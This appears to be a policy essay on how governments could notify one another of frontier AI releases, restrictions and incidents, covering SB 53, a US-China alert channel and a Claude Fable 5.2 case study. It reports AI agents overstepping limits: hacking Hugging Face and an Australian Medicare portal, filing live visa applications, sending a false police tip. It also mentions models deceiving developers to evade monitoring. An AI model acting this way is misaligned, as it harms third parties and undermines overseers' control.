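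California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations. The idea, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Any foreign ministry can read the published report on each new model, though it may not appear until the day of release.

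About every three months, the largest developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries. A release notice wouldn't cover models that are only used internally. The law lets the state share incident reports with the federal government, but it doesn't provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

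A deadline tied to release also depends on what counts as a release. In March 2025, before SB 53 became law, Google made a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental available to the public, and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they have access mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A company that wanted more time to publish could still try to use that exception by describing its launch as a large test.

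The US federal government has no such law. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review, under which developers could give security agencies early access to their models with the strongest cyber capabilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Days later the government used other powers to issue the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

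A developer may refuse the review, but the government requesting it has shown that it can take a model off the market within a day, which makes it harder to call the review voluntary.

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework resolved the doubts Hess had described in July. If Washington promised to notify its allies of every model it reviewed, they couldn't tell whether it had left one out.

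Britain relies on agreements between its AI Security Institute and developers. These agreements have led to the closest thing so far to two governments knowing about a release in advance. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published results for both. The developers gave both institutes access, so neither government had to notify the other.

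Britain's institute had early access to Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards, but this gave Britain no say in the June directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, which as written included the institute's British staff.

China's system is the only one in the table that works like a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file the service with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to clear before launching. The regulator publishes the names of services that have cleared, and had listed 346 by the end of March 2025.

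These lists are of limited use to foreign governments. Officials concentrate on what a chatbot says, including whether it respects "core socialist values", so a cleared filing is little evidence that anyone tested the model's hacking ability. The rules cover services for the public in China, and it is unclear whether a company offers such a service when it posts model weights on a foreign website for anyone to download.

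### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the official documents that followed use that term.

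The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out. By 31 December each company should:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

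The commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't report until 2028. None of the five items involves sending anything to a government. The audits could still make release notices more useful, because a government that received a notice could ask what the auditor had found.

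### Incident reports and their delays

Developers have had far more incidents to report than legislators expected when they wrote these rules. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) describe these cases in *AI Goes Off Script* and conclude that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report them.

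State laws set reporting deadlines but define reportable incidents narrowly. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

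The EU's definition may be too narrow as well. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Hugging Face hack didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously damage property, so it arguably didn't qualify. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice asks signatories for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

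OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. This is the first real test of how the EU enforces its rules on frontier models. The outcome should show whether a company can fulfill its duty to report with a brief notice. The WTO's rules on notices have never settled that question for governments.

The US government has tried to make AI companies disclose incidents without passing a law. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Officials processed none of the applications. The next day the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies had to disclose and fix such incidents, and called this a national security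 obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these companies. The task force also warned them that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, but members didn't discuss new laws or rules.

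A day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice that contains the broadest definition of an AI incident so far. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected. The document also defines near-misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Actions that an attacker prompted don't count as control incidents, because somebody instructed the agent.

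The visa applications easily fit this definition but would not have come close to meeting California's. The rules with penalties therefore cover few of the incidents that have happened. Most are covered by the advice, which has no penalties.

Companies have reason to be careful about what they write down, because a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out. The legal risk from the hacks themselves seems smaller, since the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force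 Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks was then close to expiring.

Much of the delay comes before a company knows it has anything to report. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved a few days at most. Following the agencies' advice to monitor agents and keep tamper-proof logs might shorten the delay more than a tighter deadline would.

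### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, a model that OpenAI was using for research broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It needed no password because the server would execute commands that anyone submitted through a page meant for public reports. The model reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

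OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face hack. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. That was 84 days after the breach and nearly four weeks after OpenAI found out. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

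The Australian government then lost more time. Bot Mutiny, drawing on reports in *The Guardian*, gives this sequence:

- 11 September: an official reads the email, because staff check the inbox once a day.
- 15 September: Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.
- 22 September: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.

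Nobody in the Australian government asked OpenAI a question until 12 days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and texts. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known, or may have assumed the email was enough. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

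The delay had three stages. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and nearly four more to report it, and the Australian government then took almost two weeks to follow up. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage. A named contact in Canberra, like the enquiry points that WTO members run for product rules, would probably have removed most of the third at almost no cost.

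None of the communications in the published timeline came through Washington. OpenAI emailed the agency whose server its model had entered, which is normal practice after a cyberattack and was sensible here, but none of the reporting rules in force would have required it. California's rules call for reports to the state's emergency services office and the EU's call for reports to its AI Office, so a company could comply with both without notifying the attacked country. The American advice includes a step on coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary and came out a month after OpenAI's email. Ziosi expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

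The Medicare case was also easy in one respect, because Australia is an American ally and nobody had much reason to suspect a deliberate attack by the United States once officials had read the email.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If an American AI agent got into a Chinese government server, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. The US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

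In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Six days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments said they would set up a communication mechanism and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to Wu.

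According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent added on 10 November that either government could use the channel to warn the other quickly about a serious incident with its own models, and that the two would compare how they review advanced models before deployment. The article notes that he gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert. He was due to travel with Trump to Shenzhen the following week for another meeting with Xi.

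That left nearly every element of a notification system undefined:

- **Trigger.** In September the test was a threat to national security, and in November it was a "serious incident". Neither government has published a definition or a severity scale, so it is unclear whether the Medicare breach would have qualified.
- **Duty.** A channel that allows a government to send a warning doesn't oblige it to send one.
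- **Deadline.** Bessent's words were "rapid" and "quickly", with no number of hours.
- **Recipient.** Neither side has named the office that would receive an alert or said whether anyone would staff it at night.
- **Companies.** Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a missing element, though the developers would usually be the first to know.

The last of these may matter most. OpenAI took eight weeks to learn what its model had done in Australia. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its technicians could easily have found the intrusion before OpenAI did, when Washington still had nothing to send. An alert sent after the victim complains looks like an excuse. The channel therefore depends on the domestic reporting system that Michael is still designing, and on whatever equivalent China has.

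Chinese officials would also have to believe the message. Under the American definition, an event is a control incident only if nobody told the agent to do it. Beijing would want to know whether that was true, but couldn't check without logs that the company holds. Trust was low when the talks began. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, an accusation China called groundless.

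Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other first, because agreeing to the mechanism only means acknowledging that they share vulnerabilities. He suggests designating contacts, agreeing on classes of incident and setting emergency procedures, which would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He seems right about the first hours, when even an unverifiable message gives the recipient a reason to wait. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thinks the mechanism is within easy reach but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. They have a poor record with earlier hotlines. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

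Comparing pre-release reviews may be harder than sending alerts. The White House hasn't published its framework, so American officials would have to either share the unpublished document with the Chinese government or describe it in terms too general to be useful.

China has in effect given a restriction notice. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export-control catalogue and published answers to questions about the plan, according to EconoTimes. Because the ministries announced it as a proposal, other governments and companies learned of it before it took effect, without using the channel.

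### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they hadn't released. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) explains that the companies told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

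The US government then briefed the British government. The British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

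Here information passed from company to home government to foreign government before the public heard, the same route a release notice would have to take. The conditions that made this work would be hard to reproduce by treaty. The United States and Britain have shared codebreaking secrets since the Second World War, so they already had secure lines and people cleared to use them. The companies also had little to lose, because finding a flaw in the world's encryption is alarming but also advertises their models, whereas the Medicare email was an admission of failure.

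Every country that uses the affected algorithms had an interest in an early warning, but most probably had to rely on the announcement. The US government had good reason to limit the briefing, since each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak before anyone can replace the algorithms. It may also have wanted to keep the option of using the weakness to spy on other countries, and China would be an obvious target. The US-China channel would be the least likely to carry a warning like this, however serious the consequences for both countries.

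The discovery was one of the most important AI events of the year, but it also doesn't fit any of the three kinds of AI notice, which cover releases, restrictions and accidents. The companies hadn't released the models, no government had restricted them, and nothing had gone wrong. A release notice would have come too late, because the dangerous knowledge existed as soon as the models found it in testing.

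## What a working system for AI would need

Most current proposals for overseeing frontier AI call for developers to test their models, but not for governments to warn one another about releases. Each proposal could still supply part of a notification system, because a tester has to know that a model is coming.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the September 2026 call for joint oversight on its first day, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A 21st country had joined a day later. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last function comes closest to a notification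 system, because someone would first have to report that a developer had crossed a threshold, but the call doesn't specify who.

Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories were mainly asking for oversight of other countries' companies.

On 9 November, Britain, France and Japan did sign a looser text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with six other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised common evaluation methods and early warning systems. They also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The declaration does not require signatories to tell anyone about a release, and Anthropic released a new frontier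 model on the day of the signing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days, the same length as the voluntary American review that President Trump set up in June. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in 2023 for national registries of large AI models, so that officials would at least know which models exist. A registry would help get information from companies to their home governments, a step the WTO's rules don't cover.

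Robert Trager and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if its AI regulation met an agreed standard, and certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. The standard could easily include a duty to give notice of releases.

### Claude Fable 5.2, counted back from its release

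Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the model that the company released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

The table shows, for four possible rules, what safety evidence existed on the day Anthropic would have had to notify other governments of this release. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

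| Notice | Due date | Public evidence | Private evidence from outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11 August | System card for Fable 5, two versions earlier | None on Fable 5.2 |
| 60 days | 10 September | System card for Fable 5.1; Anthropic's August risk report | No finished assessment of Fable 5.2 |
| 30 days | 10 October | The same, plus test results for Opus 5.5, a sister model | An assessment of an early Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September |
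| 14 days | 26 October | The same | The same, plus most of a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |

A notice on 11 August would have arrived three weeks before Fable 5.1 came out, so foreign officials would have been commenting on a model two versions ahead of anything they could try. They could still have influenced the test plan. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided this fell short of its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what number would have crossed the threshold. If a government had asked that in August, Anthropic would have had to answer before it knew the result.

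By 10 September, officials could have read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published nine days earlier. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had also decided to let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities. A government whose agencies run old software could have asked for a stricter setting in the next version, or for its own security staff to get access first. Because developers tend to carry safeguards over from one version to the next, a comment based on the previous model can be quite specific.

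Thirty days before release, METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already assessed an early version of the model through Anthropic's programming interface. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could have attached this assessment to a notice on 10 October. The public saw it only on release day, in a text that Anthropic had been able to review and edit.

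Tests of early versions can also mislead. According to *cyber lack of security and ai governance*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version. A government that had relied on the first results would have underestimated the model.

A notice on 26 October would have left ten working days. It would probably have been too late to retrain anything, but the launch arrangements could still have changed. A health ministry could have asked how its researchers would qualify for Mythos 5.2. A privacy regulator could have asked about Anthropic's default of keeping Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes. Even questions that sound minor can lead to regulatory action, as in Italy, where the order against DeepSeek began with a question about data.

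The most disputed safety question would have missed all four dates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The team estimated that the rate had about doubled and published this on 5 November, four days before the release. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic should have declared its threshold for this kind of risk crossed. On 10 November, the day after the release, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A foreign government couldn't have improved METR's estimate, but it might have got the company to announce its position before the launch.

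Two notices would work better than one, because a single notice would come either too early to include test results or too late for anyone to act on them. A short notice about 60 days before release would give the planned release window and the tests to come, and a follow-up at 30 days would give the first results. WTO members already follow up their notices of draft rules with addenda.

### How long a release could wait

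Developers would object that any waiting period costs them sales and gives slower rivals time to catch up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1. A 30-day wait that began when a model was ready for sale would use up more than two-fifths of the time a model like Fable 5.1 spends as the company's newest. A 90-day wait would be impractical, because to release Fable 5.1 when it did, Anthropic would have had to give notice on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out.

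But the wait can begin before the model is ready. METR had written its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before the release, so a 30-day notice period could have run during Anthropic's ordinary preparations without delaying the launch. The requirement would mainly slow companies that hurry a launch forward to answer a competitor. A notice could give a window of a week or two instead of a date, much as Russian and American missile notices stay valid for four days.

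The time needed for testing sets a minimum length for the standstill. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same to Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). A 14-day standstill contains ten business days, so testers would finish just before launch and nobody could act on what they found. Thirty days seems reasonable for a model with major new capabilities, since it would leave about two weeks for comments and replies. For a modest upgrade, 14 days would do.

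No standstill of this length would catch everything. The jailbreak behind the June directive became known within days of Fable 5's launch, despite all the testing beforehand. A release notice is useful partly because it lets foreign agencies know when to start watching.

An emergency route is harder to justify for releases than for laws. A developer might need to get a model to security teams quickly because attackers already have something similar, but it could give those teams limited access without a general launch. The EU's experience suggests that someone other than the applicant should decide whether a release qualifies, and that purely economic reasons, such as a rival's upcoming launch, shouldn't count.

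### Trade secrets and leaks

A developer that notifies dozens of governments about a model risks its competitors finding out too. The notice can leave out much of the information that companies worry about disclosing. The developer's name, the release window, the form of access and a contact would be enough for a warning, just as notices under the Hague Code give a missile's general class but not its design.

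Comments need more information than that, and companies are more guarded about sharing it. For METR's acceleration study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A notification system could copy this arrangement so that readers would know what was missing and could ask for it.

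The same episode shows how separate public and confidential versions can go wrong. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A government that received only the public version would have got the more reassuring account. A company should be free to leave evidence out of the public version, but it should not sound more certain there than in the confidential one.

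Outsiders also don't need confidential information to review how well a company reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a Norwegian research centre compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards were. A small country could do the same, because the centre was judging the documents and not the models.

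International bodies have handled secrets more sensitive than an AI developer's. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that governments and companies often have evidence of rule-breaking but withhold it because disclosure would expose their sources or help competitors. They find that cooperation improves when an international organisation can receive this evidence and keep it confidential. Their cases include nuclear monitoring, trade disputes and war crimes trials. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA's board saw American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, then demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, but secrecy had allowed the board to act on evidence that the United States was unlikely to publish.

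Carnegie and Carson also warn that such a system favours the states with the most secrets to share. Trust can also collapse. The UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s lost much of its remaining credibility in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. China would have that case in mind if a mostly American body asked to see Chinese developers' test results.

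For AI, this suggests three levels of access:

- The public gets the notice itself, no later than release day.
- Governments that accept confidentiality rules get the planned date and a summary of the tests in advance.
- A few cleared evaluators read the underlying evidence on the developer's premises, as METR did, and report only their conclusions.

The middle level is the most likely to leak. A release date is useful to rivals, and if the company is publicly traded, officials could use it to trade shares. Subscribers to the Hague Code keep their notices confidential, but a missile test date has less market value. The early notice should probably go to one named office in each country, not to a general inbox.

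The risk that release notices would help attackers is smaller than it seems, because a notice doesn't need to describe an unfixed weakness. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that companies can warn the world about broken cryptography without naming the algorithms.

### Hostile comments and absent governments

If China could comment on an American release, it might use the comments to delay the launch or seek technical details. The risk of delay seems manageable, judging by the WTO's experience. Comments there cannot legally stop a rule, although a regulator can choose to wait, as India did repeatedly with its tyre standards. Comments on AI releases could likewise have no power to stop a launch. Each government could submit one comment by a fixed deadline, which could be extended only if the developer agrees. The developer would have to reply, but could answer that the information is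 confidential.

A more realistic worry is that governments will use comments to seek commercial advantage. When China asked the EU to drop regulators' access to source code, it had a fair point about trade secrets, but the change would also have helped Chinese exporters. Most comments in any such system will be self-interested, and the officials who receive them are used to that.

The bigger danger is that the governments of the countries where frontier AI companies are based won't take part. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, did not sign the September call. The Paris Declaration offers a way around this, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed it themselves. A company can notify foreign governments directly, as OpenAI did late with Australia, without waiting for the US government to join an agreement. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September but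 not the Paris Declaration, and no Chinese company signed either document. Direct notice could therefore cover some frontier AI companies soon, though the US government could tell its companies to stop.

Conditions on market access are the strongest tool for the rest. In civil aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add American routes. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexico regained its rating in September 2023 after amending its aviation law.

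Mexican airlines badly needed American routes, though, whereas a European government that shut out an unnotified American model would also hurt its own companies. The EU is large enough to shut one out anyway, and its AI Act already obliges developers to notify the Commission of the most powerful models. Kenya and Moldova, which both signed the September call, could not credibly make that threat. Certifying jurisdictions are attractive because a group of countries applying the same condition would have more weight. The condition should be easy to meet. Countries could defensibly bar a model because its developer sent no notice, but if they barred models because officials disliked the notice, the system would become licensing and developers would stop cooperating.

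### Models that nobody can recall

Notice seems to matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can withdraw open weights after publication, so comments are only useful beforehand. A developer can still fix a hosted model after launch. For example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards after release because they blocked too many harmless questions, and it could have tightened them just as easily.

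The signatories in Paris acknowledged the risk from people who remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. A notice for an open-weight model should therefore describe what the model can do without its safeguards, and the minimum wait should be 30 days.

Notice would be hard to enforce for model weights, because a developer that wants to avoid it can post them on any website without warning. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face signed the Paris Declaration, so it could in principle ask uploaders of frontier models for proof of notice. That would catch careless developers, but determined ones could post their weights elsewhere.

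### Triggers, late lists and paid help for release notices

The missile agreements suggest that a trigger should leave no room for honest doubt. Capability thresholds fail this test badly. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but its alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a rule that applied at "twice as fast" would have produced a legitimate dispute every quarter. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid improvement.

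The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure, but it can miss a model that becomes much more capable through late improvements that use little computing. A more practical trigger might require a notice when a developer on an agreed list is about to give outsiders access to a model that it describes as more capable than its last. Neither condition could be disputed for long, and developers rarely understate a new model's improvements when they announce it. Capability results would then determine how long the standstill lasts, but not whether a notice is due.

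Such a trigger would miss changes to safeguards. Fable and Mythos are one model with different limits on what it will do for users. If Anthropic gave everyone the Mythos settings, the change could affect foreign security agencies more than most launches do, even though Anthropic would have released no new model. Developers should have to file a follow-up notice whenever they substantially loosen safeguards against serious misuse.

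Public lists of late notices have a weak record at the WTO. Members have known for years which governments don't file subsidy reports, and more than half were still late in 2026. A list would suit AI release notices better. It would cover perhaps a dozen developers, each with customers and reporters who care, and anyone could compare the notice date with the launch date. A list would be useless for models that a company uses only internally. The nearest thing to reverse notification for those models is an employee who speaks up, and governments meeting in Paris promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

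Technical help should go mainly to the countries that receive notices, since few countries would be sending any. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of work, which a rich country could easily supply but a ministry with no AI specialist could not. One shared team could brief many governments. The Paris signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and they want the existing international network of evaluation bodies to make results easier for other countries to use. Results shared this way would help a small country more than the right to comment would.

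### Restriction notices

The WTO's system already does most of what is needed for AI laws that go through a parliament or a formal rulemaking. Its gaps are services and orders aimed at a single company. Governments could close both by basing the duty to notify on a measure's effect. They would have to notify any measure that stops foreigners from using an AI model, buying AI chips or the machines that make them, or selling AI services. That rule would have covered all five restrictions compared earlier, from the American chip rule of 2022 to the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would also leave less room to argue over whether a chatbot is a "product".

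Ordinary laws can be delayed for a comment period. Sixty days is normal for product rules, and South Korea's decree and Vietnam's AI law could have allowed that much time, since both took longer to draft. Governments that want a law quickly could use an emergency route. At the WTO, the government itself decides whether there is an emergency, and an AI treaty is unlikely to give that decision to an outsider. A deadline for reviewing the measure afterwards would be a more acceptable limit on emergency use.

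For a sudden order, a government could send a notice of a few lines on the same day:

- the model or service affected;
- who loses access, and whether allies or safety researchers are exempt;
- the type of danger, in one sentence;
- a contact who can answer questions, and a date within 14 days for a meeting with affected governments.

That meeting would have taken place by 26 June, four days before public access to Fable 5 returned. Other governments could not have judged whether the jailbreak was serious, because the evidence was secret, but they could have argued about the order's scope, which extended to the British officials who had helped test the model. Security teams around the world lost both models overnight, and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recorded an episode on what the loss meant for defenders. An exemption for some of these people might have been easy to grant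 if someone in Washington had been assigned to handle such requests.

The strongest objection to giving advance notice of a restriction is that it tips off the target. This is a good reason to skip notice for restrictions on model weights, but a poor one for most other measures, as Japan showed when it published draft controls on chipmaking equipment. Governments could give confidential advance notice only to allies. The briefing Britain received about the cryptography flaw suggests this works between close partners, but it would leave out the countries most likely to misread a restriction.

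Reverse notification is the most promising feature. A developer that loses a market knows it immediately and has good reason to tell its government, which can then file the notice itself. Members already do something similar informally when they complain in the TBT Committee about unannounced measures. A formal version for AI would also produce a public list of unreported restrictions. But it depends on companies being willing to complain. DeepSeek's owners and Anthropic have lawyers, but a small foreign start-up might just leave the market without complaining.

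Some of the other tools suit restrictions less well. Courts that set aside unnotified rules need a shared legal order like the EU's, and governments at the WTO have already rejected automatic penalties for late notices. Conditions on market access would mean answering an unannounced ban with another ban. Paid help should work, though, because Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania already do the same job for many product rules. A country drafting its first AI law could give the task to the office that handles its product rules.
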